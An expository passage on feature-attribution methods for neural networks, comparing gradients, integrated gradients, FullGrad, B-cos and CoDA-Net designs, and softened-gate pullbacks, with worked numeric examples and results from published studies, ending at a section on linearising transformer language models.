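Gradient times input and integrated gradients agree if a ReLU network has no bias terms and the baseline is zero. Multiplying z by a positive number k multiplies ReLU(z) by k as well. Without biases, every layer passes this factor on, so f(kx) = k·f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to k gives ∇f(kx)·x = f(x), and setting k to 1 gives

f(x) = ∇f(x)·x

The contributions therefore add up exactly to the output. Scaling the input also leaves the sign of every weighted sum unchanged, so no gate flips on the line from zero to x, and the gradient is constant along that line. The average gradient in the formula for integrated gradients is then the gradient at x, and the score of feature i is xi·∂f/∂xi. Both results assume that x does not lie on a region boundary.

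For example, if we drop the −1 from the two-gate network, the output at (2, 1) is 2·3 − 3·1 = 3. The contributions are still −2 and 5, and integrated gradients give the same two numbers. The explanation is now complete because the contributions sum to the output, but the network without the −1 computes a different function from the original.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved the link to integrated gradients and used it to save computation. Integrated gradients normally need 20 to 300 gradient evaluations per image, while a bias-free network needs one. They trained three standard classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, with and without biases:

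| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Gap between the two methods with biases | Gap without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.2% | 78.5% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG-16 | 90.4% | 90.3% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.6% | 91.1% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Accuracy is how often the correct label is among the network's top five predictions. The gap is the average relative difference between gradient times input and integrated gradients. The two methods give very different maps in the ordinary networks. The small gap in the bias-free networks comes from approximating the integral numerically.

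In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska (2020) set the biases of more than 20 trained ImageNet classifiers to zero. This ruined most of the modern ones, all of which used batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the activations inside a network. When she instead reduced the biases gradually and retrained the networks, VGG-16 recovered all of its original performance and ResNet-50 more than 99%.

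She then tested whether completeness had improved the maps of ResNet-50 by measuring how much of an image she could remove, following the map, before the network changed its classification. The signed maps became more accurate, but the best unsigned maps were no better than before, and she concluded that "completeness is not essential for interpretability". The evidence comes mainly from one network and one measure, but it suggests that a correct sum is only weak evidence that a map ranks the pixels well, while still being useful for accounting for the network's output.

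Removing the bias parameters may not remove every bias. B-cos networks have no bias parameters, but *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) reports that they can learn to use reliable features, such as the edges of the image, as a substitute.

### Why one score per feature is not enough

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that the conflict between sensitivity and completeness applies to saliency maps in general, not just to particular methods. They require a map to stay constant within a linear region, since the network applies the same formula everywhere in it. They also require completeness, but in a looser sense than usual, in which the map and the input together must determine the output. Under the usual definition the conflict would be obvious, because constant scores cannot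 add up to an output that varies.

Even with the looser definition, no saliency map can have both properties for every piecewise-linear function. With D input features, the formula in a region has D weights and a bias term, or D + 1 numbers, but the map has only D scores, so two different formulas must share a map. For example, −x1 + 5·x2 − 2 and −x1 + 5·x2 − 3 have the same gradient, so the gradient and the input don't determine whether the output at (2, 1) is 1 or 0. The counting argument also requires the scores to vary continuously with the weights and the bias term. Otherwise, one score could encode two numbers by interleaving their digits, though such a map would be unreadable.

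The theorem does not apply to bias-free networks, because their formula for each region has only D numbers. It is also narrower than the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns whether a large score shows that a feature is important.

Integrated gradients are complete, so they have to vary within a region. Srinivas and Fleuret consider this a fault and illustrate it with a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both features are at most 1, and 3·x1 + x2 when both are greater than 1. Three points in the second region have the same gradient but different rankings:

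| Point | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (4.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (6, 2) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (12, 4) | (10, 6) |

At (1.5, 1.5), integrated gradients rank x2 first, although the output is three times as sensitive to x1. There is a good defence of this ranking, however. Their function drops to zero outside the two regions, which no ReLU network can do, but the following network agrees with it inside both and has the same integrated gradients:

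[x1 + 2·ReLU(x1 − 1)] + [3·x2 − 2·ReLU(x2 − 1)]

Each bracket contains only one feature. At (1.5, 1.5) the first bracket equals 2.5 and the second equals 3.5, which are exactly the integrated gradients. Setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 2.5, much less than its contribution of 4.5 would predict. Both methods are correct in this example, because integrated gradients give the effect of removing a feature and the gradient gives the effect of changing it slightly.

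### Full-gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret's solution is to stop assigning scores to input features alone. Full-gradients consist of the gradient and one extra number for each bias inside the network, which is the bias times the rate at which the output changes with it:

f(x) = ∇ₓf·x + ∇_b f·b

The proof treats each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so the bias-free identity applies to it. At (2, 1) in the two-gate network, the full-gradients are (−1, 5) for the features and −2 for the first hidden unit, which is its internal bias of −1 times an effective weight of 2. These numbers are constant throughout the region, and together with the input they recover the output.

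The method needs no baseline, but it can assign credit to constants in the network instead of the input. In the saturation example, where f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and x = 2, full-gradients assign the whole output to the constant 1 and nothing to x. This describes the calculation correctly, but it is of little help to someone who wants to know which features mattered.

In a convolutional network, each bias acts at every position in the image, so the extra numbers form small pictures. A version called FullGrad adds these pictures to the map of contributions. The result again has one score per pixel, so the impossibility theorem applies to it, and Srinivas and Fleuret call it an approximation. In their test on VGG-16, blacking out the pixels that FullGrad ranked lowest changed the output less than blacking out those that four other methods ranked lowest.

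Grabska-Barwińska doubts that the biases explain this success. Any layer's activations, multiplied by their gradients and added to the bias terms of the later layers, also give a complete account of the output, so a network has one such account per layer. For a photograph of a gazelle, most of VGG-16's bias maps highlighted the animal, but the map for the last convolutional layer was strongest around the edges of the picture. She got better results when she replaced the bias maps with activation maps. *LibraGrad* (2024) describes a later variant for vision transformers, FullGrad+, that adds up both kinds of map.

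### How the position of zero changes a map

A contribution measures a feature's distance from zero, and zero depends on how someone encoded the data. Suppose we subtract 1 from both inputs of the two-gate network and correct its internal bias to match:

f = 2·ReLU(u1 + u2 + 1) − 3·ReLU(u1 − u2)

The point (2, 1) is now (1, 0). The output is still 1 and the gradient is still (−1, 5), but the contributions are −1 and 0 instead of −2 and 5, and the bias term is +2 instead of −2. The second feature's contribution went from the largest to zero, although the prediction did not change.

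Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, ran this test on handwritten digits. They trained a ReLU network on MNIST images in which black was 0 and white was 1. They then built a second network for images in which black was −1 and white was 0, by copying the weights and adjusting only the first layer's biases. The two networks give the same output for every digit and are 98.3% accurate.

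The gradient maps were identical for both networks, as were those of guided backpropagation and PatternNet, two methods for finding the input patterns that activate a network's neurons. Gradient times input produced different maps, because the black background always scores zero in the first encoding and the white strokes of the digit always score zero in the second. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the inputs layer by layer. Its maps also differed, as expected, because Ancona and colleagues prove that its basic version equals gradient times input in ReLU networks.

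When the data were shifted uniformly, the integrated gradients maps changed if the baseline was an image of zeros but not if it was a black image, because black shifted with the data. But a black baseline protects only against uniform shifts. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern to every image, the pattern appeared in the maps for both baselines. They then calculated a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the map for a digit. Of the attribution methods they tested, only PatternAttribution, which takes its reference point from how the data vary, was unaffected.

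Integrated gradients give the same scores if the baseline is shifted along with the data, because the formula uses only the difference between input and baseline and the gradients along the path between them. The failures in these cases come from assuming that zero or black means "nothing there" in every encoding, and they do not show that the method is arbitrary once the baseline is fixed.

Black is also a doubtful way to represent absence in ordinary photographs. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that with a baseline of zero, pixels at or near zero can never show up on the map, so the map mostly misses dark objects. Sarpong and Commey list alternatives, including the average input, random training examples and a blurred copy of the image. They regard every additive attribution as relative to such choices and ask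 researchers to report which ones they made.

The digit maps of Veness and colleagues display the effective weights without multiplying them by the input. This avoids the problem that multiplication introduces, but it also means the maps do not show how much each pixel contributed to the prediction.

### When the gradient and the effective weights differ

The gradient and the effective weights are the same in a ReLU network, but many newer networks have smooth gates, for which they differ. A common smooth unit, SiLU, computes z·σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid function. We can treat σ(z) as a gate that is partly open. Holding it fixed gives an effective weight of σ(z), but the gradient also takes account of the gate opening further as z rises:

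σ(z) + z·σ(z)·(1 − σ(z))

| z | Output | Effective weight | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| −2 | −0.24 | 0.12 | −0.09 |

The effective weight times z always gives the output, while the gradient gives the effect of a small change in z. At z = −2 the effective weight is positive but the gradient is negative, because raising z slightly makes the output more negative. Rebuilding the output from the gradient requires a correction, which Srinivas and Fleuret call an implicit bias. At z = 1, for example, the gradient is 0.93 and the correction is −0.20, which gives an output of 0.93·1 − 0.20 = 0.73. So with smooth gates, reproducing the output and predicting small changes require different maps.

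The same applies to layer normalisation, which rescales each set of activations, and to attention, which mixes information from different positions using weights it calculates from the input. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) argue that the effective weights, which they call the pullback, are the proper generalisation of a linear model's weights. They replaced gradients with pullbacks in four explanation methods and compared the results on three ImageNet classifiers with five measures of quality. The pullback versions did better in 46 of 60 comparisons.

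This is only weak support for preferring effective weights to gradients. Two of the three classifiers have ReLU gates, for which the exact effective weights and the gradient are the same. To make them differ, Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced the hard gates with soft ones when calculating the explanation, but not when making the prediction. The improvement in those two networks must come from this softening, which makes the linear map inexact. Only the third classifier, a vision transformer, tests whether effective weights work better than gradients.

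Some smooth units also can't be treated as gates. Ancona and colleagues show that layer-wise relevance propagation replaces a unit's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. For SiLU this ratio is σ(z), but for a plain sigmoid unit, whose output at zero is 0.5, it is about 50 at z = 0.01 and grows without limit as z approaches zero. In their experiments, the method failed to produce meaningful maps for such units.

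### An attribution built from all the regions

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) question choosing a method by the axioms it satisfies, such as completeness. They consider methods that are complete, give a score of zero to features the model ignores, and score the sum of two models by adding their scores. For smooth models and under a mild stability condition, any such method gives the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder whose upper bound depends on the model's curvature. If the model is nearly linear, all these methods give nearly the same scores.

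They suggest that this extends to ReLU networks through smooth approximations. But a ReLU network has sharp bends, so a closer smooth approximation has greater curvature, which loosens the bound on the remainder. The gaps of 79% to 98% that Hesse and colleagues measured in ordinary networks also show that integrated gradients can satisfy the axioms without resembling gradient times input.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau build their own attributions from functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. The researcher chooses the score each feature gets for such a function. Any continuous model is the limit of sums of these functions, so its scores follow by addition. For a piecewise-linear network, a feature's score becomes a weighted sum of the network's outputs at the centres of its linear regions, including the bias term. The scores chosen for the box functions determine the weights and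 the centres.

In one version, a feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary over their whole range. Suppose both inputs of the two-gate network range from 0 to 2. With x1 fixed at 2, the input stays in one region as x2 varies. The output at the region's centre is 1, so x1 scores 1. With x2 fixed at 1, the input passes through two regions of equal length as x1 varies. The outputs at their centres are 1 and 1.5, so x2 scores the average of the two, 1.25.

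This approach accounts for the bias term and does not depend on which region the input is in. However, the scores do not satisfy completeness, and in this version adding 10 to every output would add 10 to every feature's score, even for features the network ignores. The scores also depend on the network's behaviour far from the input, so the linear map at the input no longer has a special role. For models with many features, Taimeskhanov and Garreau estimate the scores by random sampling instead of going through the regions.

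### From scores to a picture

A colour image has three scores per pixel, one for each channel, but a map usually shows only one, so the scores have to be combined for display. If a pixel's contributions are 3, −2 and −1, adding them gives 0 and leaves the pixel blank, while taking the largest absolute value gives 3. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value of the gradient, whereas maps of contributions commonly use the sum.

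Taking absolute values discards the sign, which matters more for some uses than others. Srinivas and Fleuret tried to turn images of an 8 into a 3 by erasing pixels, which requires finding the strokes that support 8 and count against 3. FullGrad did this better without absolute values. For ranking pixels by importance in photographs, it did better with absolute values and with each internal map rescaled from 0 to 1. On MNIST, the same kind of ranking worked better without the rescaling. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to choose the display that suits their use.

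Signs are informative only if they are correct, and in Ancona and colleagues' tests on Inception V3, a large image classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a pixel's effect was positive or negative. Rescaling has a drawback too, because it makes a map of tiny biases count as much as a map of large ones. As Grabska-Barwińska observes, the deeper layers of a network usually contain more of these maps at a lower resolution, so FullGrad gives coarse, blurry information too much weight.

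## The view that the linear map must be made readable first

Gradients, contributions and integrated gradients all start from the weights that ordinary training produces. In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele object that these weights give a ReLU network an accurate linear map that people generally cannot read. They add that the map scores poorly on measures of interpretability. Other researchers had produced better-looking maps of the same networks, but these were often less faithful. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele instead change the network so that training makes its weights resemble the input patterns that matter for the task.

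### Why accurate weights can be hard to read

In a linear model, a weight may be there only to cancel something out. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* notes that a classifier's weights need not look like the relevant signal if the data also contain distractors, such as the background of a photograph. Suppose that x1 is the sum of a signal and some background, and x2 is the background alone. To recover the signal, a model has to compute x1 − x2. Its weight on x2 is as large as its weight on x1, although x2 contains none of the signal. These weights are correct, but anyone who expects them to look like the signal will misread them.

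In a deep network, the gates also determine the weights in a highly nonlinear way. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele think this is why the contributions in ReLU networks represent what the network has learned so poorly (*Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, 2021).

### CoDA-Nets

The design they proposed in that paper, the CoDA-Net, consists of units that calculate their own weights from the input:

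output = w(x)·x, where w(x) = g(A·B·x + b)

A and B are learned matrices, b is a learned vector, and g rescales the result so that its length is at most 1. The output therefore cannot exceed the length of x, and it reaches that limit only if w(x) points in the same direction as x. A unit could reach the limit for every input by copying x into w(x), but A and B pass the input through a small number of dimensions, so w(x) can align with only a few patterns. Böhle and colleagues trained one such unit, limited to three dimensions, on 3,072 noisy images of three handwritten digits. The three directions it learned looked like the digits without the noise.

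A classifier trained this way needs a large output for the correct class, which pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class. This pressure fades once the classifier is confident, so the method divides the final output by a large constant. The units must then align more closely before the classifier can become confident.

The journal version, *Optimising for Interpretability* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2021), gives accuracies of 93.0% to 94.1% for CoDA-Nets on CIFAR-10, against 93.6% for a standard ResNet-110. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a CoDA-Net reached 54.4% and a ResNet-34 52.0%. The main drawback was that calculating and rescaling a separate weight vector for every unit made training slow and took a lot of memory, although a less demanding way of limiting the vectors' length helped.

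### How a B-cos unit rewards alignment

B-cos networks create the same pressure with ordinary stored weights. A normal unit computes w·x, which equals ‖w‖·‖x‖·cos(x, w). Here ‖w‖ and ‖x‖ are the lengths of the two vectors, and the cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A B-cos unit fixes the length of w at 1 and raises the cosine to a power B, while keeping its sign:

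B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ · |cos(x, w)|^B · sign(cos(x, w))

Because w has length 1, we can also write this as an ordinary weighted sum with a correction factor:

B-cos(x; w) = (w·x) · |cos(x, w)|^(B−1)

If B is 1, the factor disappears and the unit is linear. Whatever B is, the output cannot exceed ‖x‖, and only a perfectly aligned weight vector reaches that limit. For the input (3, 4), which has length 5, three possible weight vectors give these outputs:

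| Weights | Cosine | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 4.80 | 4.61 | 4.51 |
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 3.00 | 1.80 | 1.39 |

Raising B from 1 to 2.5 reduces the output of the well-aligned weights (0.8, 0.6) by about 6% and that of the badly aligned weights (1, 0) by more than half.

This affects what the network learns because the training loss falls as the logit for the correct class grows. A B-cos network can't raise that logit by making its weights longer, as an ordinary network can, so it has to turn its weights towards the input in every layer. With a larger B, a badly aligned layer weakens the signal more, so the alignment has to be closer.

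A larger B also makes the subtraction in the background example less useful. With weights (1, −1), scaled to length 1, and a signal of 1, a linear unit outputs 0.71 however strong the background is. With B = 2, the unit no longer cancels the background, and its output falls from 0.50 with no background to 0.22 with a background of 1. *B-cos Networks* shows the effect on weights with two small classification tasks that share one cluster of points but differ in the position of the other class. The best linear weights for the shared cluster differ between the tasks, but at high B the best weights point at the cluster in both. The weights then act as a prototype, and an input belongs to the class if it looks like them. They are easier to read because the design discourages a kind of calculation that ordinary networks use freely, so the network can be expected to lose some accuracy.

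Training a network to resist adversarial changes to its inputs also aligns its weights more closely with its inputs, but B-cos networks get this alignment from their architecture.

### From the units to a contribution map

For a given input, each unit's factor |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) is just a number between 0 and 1, like a gate that is partly open. Multiplying each row of a layer's weight matrix by its unit's factor gives a matrix W̃, and the layers collapse as they do in a ReLU network:

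f(x) = W̃_L · … · W̃_2 · W̃_1 · x = W(x)·x

The factors already make the layers nonlinear, so the network doesn't need ReLUs. The contribution map for a class shows the contributions from that class's row of W(x), added up over the colour channels at each pixel.

As in a ReLU network, this map would leave out any bias terms. *B-cos Alignment* describes B-cos versions of a small ResNet with biases left in the normalisation layers. With some types of normalisation, the bias term accounted for most of the difference between the two highest-scoring classes. The convolutional B-cos networks therefore have no bias parameters. For vision transformers, the pixel map is still incomplete. Attention is linear for each input, but transformers also add a learned code for each position in the image, and the map leaves out the part of the output that comes from these codes.

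Colour images also need a different encoding. In the usual one, a black pixel is (0, 0, 0) and contributes nothing, so a network that has to produce large outputs will favour bright regions. B-cos networks use six channels, [r, g, b, 1−r, 1−g, 1−b], which sum to 3 for every pixel. The direction of a pixel's vector then also identifies its colour, whereas in three channels pure red (1, 0, 0) and an almost black pixel (0.001, 0, 0) point in the same direction. The weights for a pixel can therefore be converted back into a colour, and the result often looks like a cut-out of the object in its natural colours.

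These pictures show only pixels whose total contribution is positive, so they leave out the evidence against the class that the underlying contribution map contains.

### The localisation test

To compare maps by more than their looks, Böhle and colleagues adapted an existing test in their work on CoDA-Nets. They put nine images of different classes into a 3×3 grid, using images that the network classifies confidently and correctly on their own. They then draw the map for each class in the grid and calculate

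score = positive contributions in the correct cell / positive contributions in the whole grid

If the map for "goldfinch" has positive contributions of 8 in the goldfinch's cell and 2 elsewhere, it scores 80%. A map with randomly placed contributions scores 11% on average. Vision transformers compare distant parts of an image, and such a grid looks very unlike their training data, so they process the grid one window at a time. The grids used for them are 2×2, and a random map scores 25%.

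*B-cos Alignment* has results for many networks trained on ImageNet. In this selection, accuracy is how often the network's first choice is correct:

| Network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, B-cos | Localisation, B-cos map | Integrated gradients, same B-cos network | Integrated gradients, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 70.4% | 69.0% | 85.6% | 59.2% | 21.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.9% | 90.2% | 57.5% | 26.9% |
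| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 76.6% | 93.4% | 46.3% | 24.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.5% | 77.5% | 69.6% | 31.9% | 23.1% |
| Large vision transformer with convolutional first layers (2×2 grids) | 77.9% | 77.8% | 87.3% | 57.4% | 42.0% |

The B-cos maps beat integrated gradients on every network. In detailed comparisons on a ResNet-152 and a DenseNet-201, they also beat the gradient, gradient times input, LIME and several others. Grad-CAM came closest, but it explains only the last part of a network and produces coarse maps. Integrated gradients did much better on B-cos networks than on ordinary ones, which suggests that the training changed the networks and not just how the maps are drawn.

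An experiment on CIFAR-10 isolates the effect of alignment better, because it varies B and keeps the architecture the same. Each neuron outputs the larger of two B-cos values, so the network with B = 1 is an ordinary piecewise-linear one. Accuracy was 93.5% at B = 1, peaked at 93.8% at B = 1.25, and fell to 93.2% at B = 2 and 92.4% at B = 2.5. Localisation improved markedly as B rose. All these networks have equally exact linear maps, so exactness can't explain the improvement.

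B-cos networks lose little accuracy on CIFAR-10 and, for older convolutional designs, on ImageNet, where the loss was at most 2 percentage points under standard training. Other designs lost more, with a drop of 10.3 points for the smallest vision transformer and 5.0 for ConvNeXt-Tiny. *B-cos Alignment* attributes the ConvNeXt-Tiny loss partly to a training procedure that other researchers had tuned for the original network. The first B-cos networks also took up to 60% longer to train and run than ordinary networks of the same size.

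### Explaining features inside the network

The computation between any two layers can be collapsed into one matrix, so the same method can explain a hidden unit or show how much it contributes to a class. Predictions can then be described using features larger than pixels. In a B-cos DenseNet-121, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele found units that respond to wheels, faces or eyes across changes in colour, size and pose. They checked the first 100 images by hand for each of the five units they present in detail.

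Several other units responded mainly to watermarks. A watermark has nothing to do with the object in a photograph, but it helps a classifier if it appears only in some classes. Veness and colleagues hoped their maps would rule out this kind of wrong reason, and the explanation of a hidden unit revealed it. To show that a given prediction depends on such a unit, one also has to check the unit's contribution to the class score.

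CoDA-Nets can also replace only the later layers of an ordinary trained network. The prediction then splits exactly into contributions from the features that the earlier layers compute. The maps trace the prediction back only to those features, so they lose pixel-level detail, but the method becomes practical for ImageNet. Böhle and colleagues let the user decide how much detail to give up for accuracy.

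### Diffusion models and graphs

B-cos layers have since spread beyond image classification. In *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) put them into Stable Diffusion, which generates an image from a text prompt by removing noise in steps. The linear map then runs from the prompt's words to the image's pixels. They trained the model on 100,000 captioned 64×64 images of bananas, cats, goats, flamingos and penguins.

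The map is incomplete here because the noisy starting image and the time step also affect the output, acting as bias terms. To see how much the map misses, Bernold and colleagues used only the prompt and the map to rebuild a picture of a penguin with a green hat. The result was too dark, but after they rescaled each pair of complementary channels to add up to 1, the mean squared error was only 0.0045. They tested only one picture, and the rescaling corrects some of the loss that the comparison is supposed to measure.

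Bernold and colleagues also gave each word a relevance score, its share of the total contribution to the image. On average, "flamingo" scored 27.8%, "banana" 20.6%, "a" 3.0% and "or" 1.9%. When the model failed to draw a shark, the word "shark" scored 0.18%, so they propose using low scores to detect missing objects. The idea is plausible, but the shark is an easy case because sharks were not among the five objects in the training data. The score also adds up all six colour channels, so if a word makes a pixel redder by raising r and lowering 1−r by the same amount, the change adds nothing to the word's score. Bernold and colleagues concede that the B-cos model produces worse images than the ordinary one.

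Graph networks, which process data such as molecules as nodes joined by edges, suit the method better. *B-cos GNNs* shows that a prediction splits exactly into contributions from each feature of each node, as long as the network combines neighbouring nodes by adding them up. Graphs also make it easier to build tests with a known answer. In one test, a molecule contains a benzene ring with two halogen atoms, and the network must identify the halogen (chlorine, fluorine or bromine) and the relative position of the two atoms (three possibilities). Getting all nine combinations right requires using both the atom types and the structure. The correct explanation is the ring's six carbons and the two halogens.

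On benchmarks of this kind, the B-cos maps matched the known answer better than integrated gradients, an explainer that searches for an important subgraph, and GSAT, a graph network with a built-in explanation mechanism, though predictive accuracy dropped slightly. These benchmarks give better evidence than localisation in photographs, because the label depends on a specific set of atoms rather than a whole cell of a grid. However, when the graphs represented handwritten digits, the maps showed some contributions in the empty corners of the image, which came from the features that encode each node's coordinates.

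### Softening the gates of a trained network

All these methods require training, even B-cosification, which converts an existing network into a B-cos network and then trains it further. Satkiewicz and colleagues argue that ordinary trained networks already contain well-aligned weights and that hard gates hide them. If a ReLU receives −0.01, the pattern it detects vanishes from the linear map, although a tiny change to the image would bring it back.

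Their remedy, Semantic Pullbacks, is the softening mentioned earlier, which changes the map but not the prediction. Each ReLU's gate, normally 0 or 1, becomes Φ(z/0.6), where z is the unit's weighted sum and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The gate now rises gradually from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at z = 0. Max-pooling normally sends the whole signal back to the largest value in a patch, but here it shares the signal among all the values in the patch.

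If small changes to the image make z follow a normal distribution centered on its current value, Φ gives the probability that the gate is open. The softened map would then approximate the average of the exact maps for nearby images. This approximation assumes that the units vary independently, which is doubtful when many of them respond to the same edge or texture.

The two-gate ReLU network from the beginning, f = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 3·ReLU(x1 − x2), shows what softening does. At (1, 1.1) the second gate is just shut, because it receives −0.1. The exact weights are (2, 2), which hide the fact that the network compares x1 with x2. The softened gates are 0.97 and 0.43, and the weights become (0.63, 3.23), which make the comparison visible. But they no longer describe the calculation at this point:

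| Change to x1 | Actual change in output | Exact weights predict | Softened weights predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.03 |
| +0.5 | −0.20 | +1.00 | +0.32 |
| −0.5 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.32 |

The softened weights do better only where the change opens the second gate, and even there they get the direction wrong. The softened parts, together with a bias term softened in the same way, add up to 2.26, while the network's output is 2.20. The softened map is therefore better understood as a rough description of how the network behaves around an input than as its computation at that input.

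The measurements fit this reading. Semantic Pullbacks improved on gradients in 33 of 40 comparisons on ReLU networks and 13 of 20 on a vision transformer. Of the other 14 comparisons, seven got worse and seven were inconclusive. Infidelity, the gap between predicted and actual changes, improved in all 12 of its comparisons. On ResNet-50 it fell from 83.3 to 6.0 when softened weights replaced the gradient. This test replaces whole patches of the image with noise, which flips many gates, so a map averaged over a neighbourhood has an advantage. It also rescales each map to its best fit first, so it measures whether the map's proportions are correct, not its sizes. A measure of how much a map changes when the image changes slightly also fell on ResNet-50, from 0.95 to 0.12, but smoother gates should have that effect whether or not the map is right.

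Satkiewicz and colleagues also move the image repeatedly in the direction of the softened map and use the total change in the image as the explanation. Ten steps towards "ostrich" added recognisable necks and beaks to photographs that contained no ostrich, while the same procedure with gradients mostly produced noise. These pictures show what the network associates with ostriches, but they do not explain why it classified a particular photograph as it did. The procedure also made the maps for the correct class and a random class more alike. On ResNet-50 their average correlation was 0.21, compared with almost zero for gradients. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that this is because the classes share visual features.

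### Whether good localisation shows agreement with the model

One objection is that a map with a high localisation score may match what people expect without showing what the network used. Suppose a network recognises goldfinches by the twigs they sit on. A map that highlights the bird and a map that highlights the twig both score 100% on the grid, provided they stay inside the goldfinch's cell. The same problem arises if the network relies on a watermark. The test can detect a map that highlights the wrong image in the grid, but not one that highlights the wrong feature within the correct image.

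Defenders can reply that the correct answer in the grid does not come from human judgement. The network recognises each image on its own, so its evidence for "goldfinch" should lie in the goldfinch's cell. This is reasonable for convolutional networks, whose filters cover small patches and are unaffected by what is in a distant cell. But it isn't guaranteed, and *B-cos Alignment* acknowledges that small contributions from other cells may be faithful to the model even though the test penalises them. The score rose further when it counted only the 11,300 or so strongest pixels, so a less complete map can score higher than a complete one.

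Besides citing the grid results, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele argue that the map is faithful by construction because W(x) is the matrix the network actually applies. The map is faithful in the sense that it reproduces the output, but so does the map from a ReLU network without bias terms, and they regard ReLU maps as unsatisfactory. The advantage they claim for B-cos maps must therefore come from the alignment, and the evidence for that is the localisation scores and how the pictures look.

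Proponents' best counterexample to the charge that the maps merely please people is a case in which the maps looked wrong. The maps of a B-cos ResNet-18 highlighted the edges of every image, whatever it showed, because the network used the edges as a substitute for bias terms. The edges apparently raised the scores of all classes, and the object's features then lowered the scores of the wrong ones. Subtracting the average map over all classes made the object reappear. The researchers then changed the training targets so that the network would use the object as positive evidence, and the new maps focused on the object. The original maps had exposed something that nobody would have drawn by hand. However, the diagnosis relied on the same linear map, and altering the edges would have tested it independently.

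Böhle and colleagues ran a test of that kind on CoDA-Nets. They removed pixels from the image, starting with those the map ranked lowest, and tracked the probability of the correct class. They chose this order because blanking out important pixels creates artefacts that can themselves change the prediction. The maps did well, which indicates that the low-ranked pixels mattered little. This is evidence about the model and not about human expectations, though it is weaker evidence about the top-ranked pixels.

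Alignment also does not guarantee that a feature's contribution equals the effect of removing it. For example, a B-cos unit with weights (1, 0), B = 2 and input (3, 4) has an output of 1.8, with contributions of 1.8 from x1 and 0 from x2. Setting x2 to zero raises the output to 3, because the input then points in the same direction as the weights. So x2 lowers the output by 1.2 but does not appear on the map, because it affects the output only through the factor that scales the weights.

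## The same idea applied to language models

Most current language models are transformers, which are not piecewise linear. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. Each layer then passes information between positions (attention) and processes each position separately (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP). The model uses the numbers at the last position to calculate a logit for every possible next token.

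A transformer's attention weights, normalisation factors and smooth gates can change whenever the input changes, even slightly, so it has no linear regions, unlike a ReLU network. But if we hold these quantities at the values they take for a particular prompt, the output becomes a linear function of the embeddings.

### Freezing the nonlinear parts

Normalisation divides a vector by its typical size:

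norm(x) = x / r(x)

Here r(x) is the root mean square of the vector's entries. For x = (3, 4), r is 3.54 and the output is (0.85, 1.13). If we freeze r at 3.54, the layer multiplies its input by 0.28. The frozen layer matches the real layer at (3, 4) but not at (6, 8), where it gives (1.70, 2.26) while the real layer still gives (0.85, 1.13).

The MLPs contain smooth gates. For a unit such as SiLU, also called Swish, we freeze the factor σ(z) and keep z, as described earlier. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, multiplies two weighted sums together and applies Swish to one of them:

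SwiGLU(x) = Swish(W·x) ⊗ (Z·x)

The symbol ⊗ means multiplication entry by entry. Freezing Swish(W·x) leaves fixed multiples of Z·x, which is linear in x.

In attention, each position i computes a score for itself and every earlier position j. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights α_ij that add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The position then collects a weighted sum of linear maps of the tokens. *Contribution Weights* (2026) writes this out for a layer with several attention heads, which work in parallel and have their own weights and matrices:

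o_i = Σ_h Σ_j α_ij(h) · x_j · W_V(h) · W_O(h)

Softmax is the only nonlinear step here, so freezing the α's makes the output linear in the tokens x_j.

Everything else in the model is addition or multiplication by fixed matrices, provided it has no bias terms, which many open models leave out. The layers therefore collapse into one matrix per token:

y = J_0·x_0 + J_1·x_1 + … + J_k·x_k

Each matrix depends on the whole prompt but multiplies only its own token's embedding. The logit of a candidate word is a linear function of y, so it splits into one contribution per token. These contributions form a saliency map for text.

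### Golden's equivalent linear mappings

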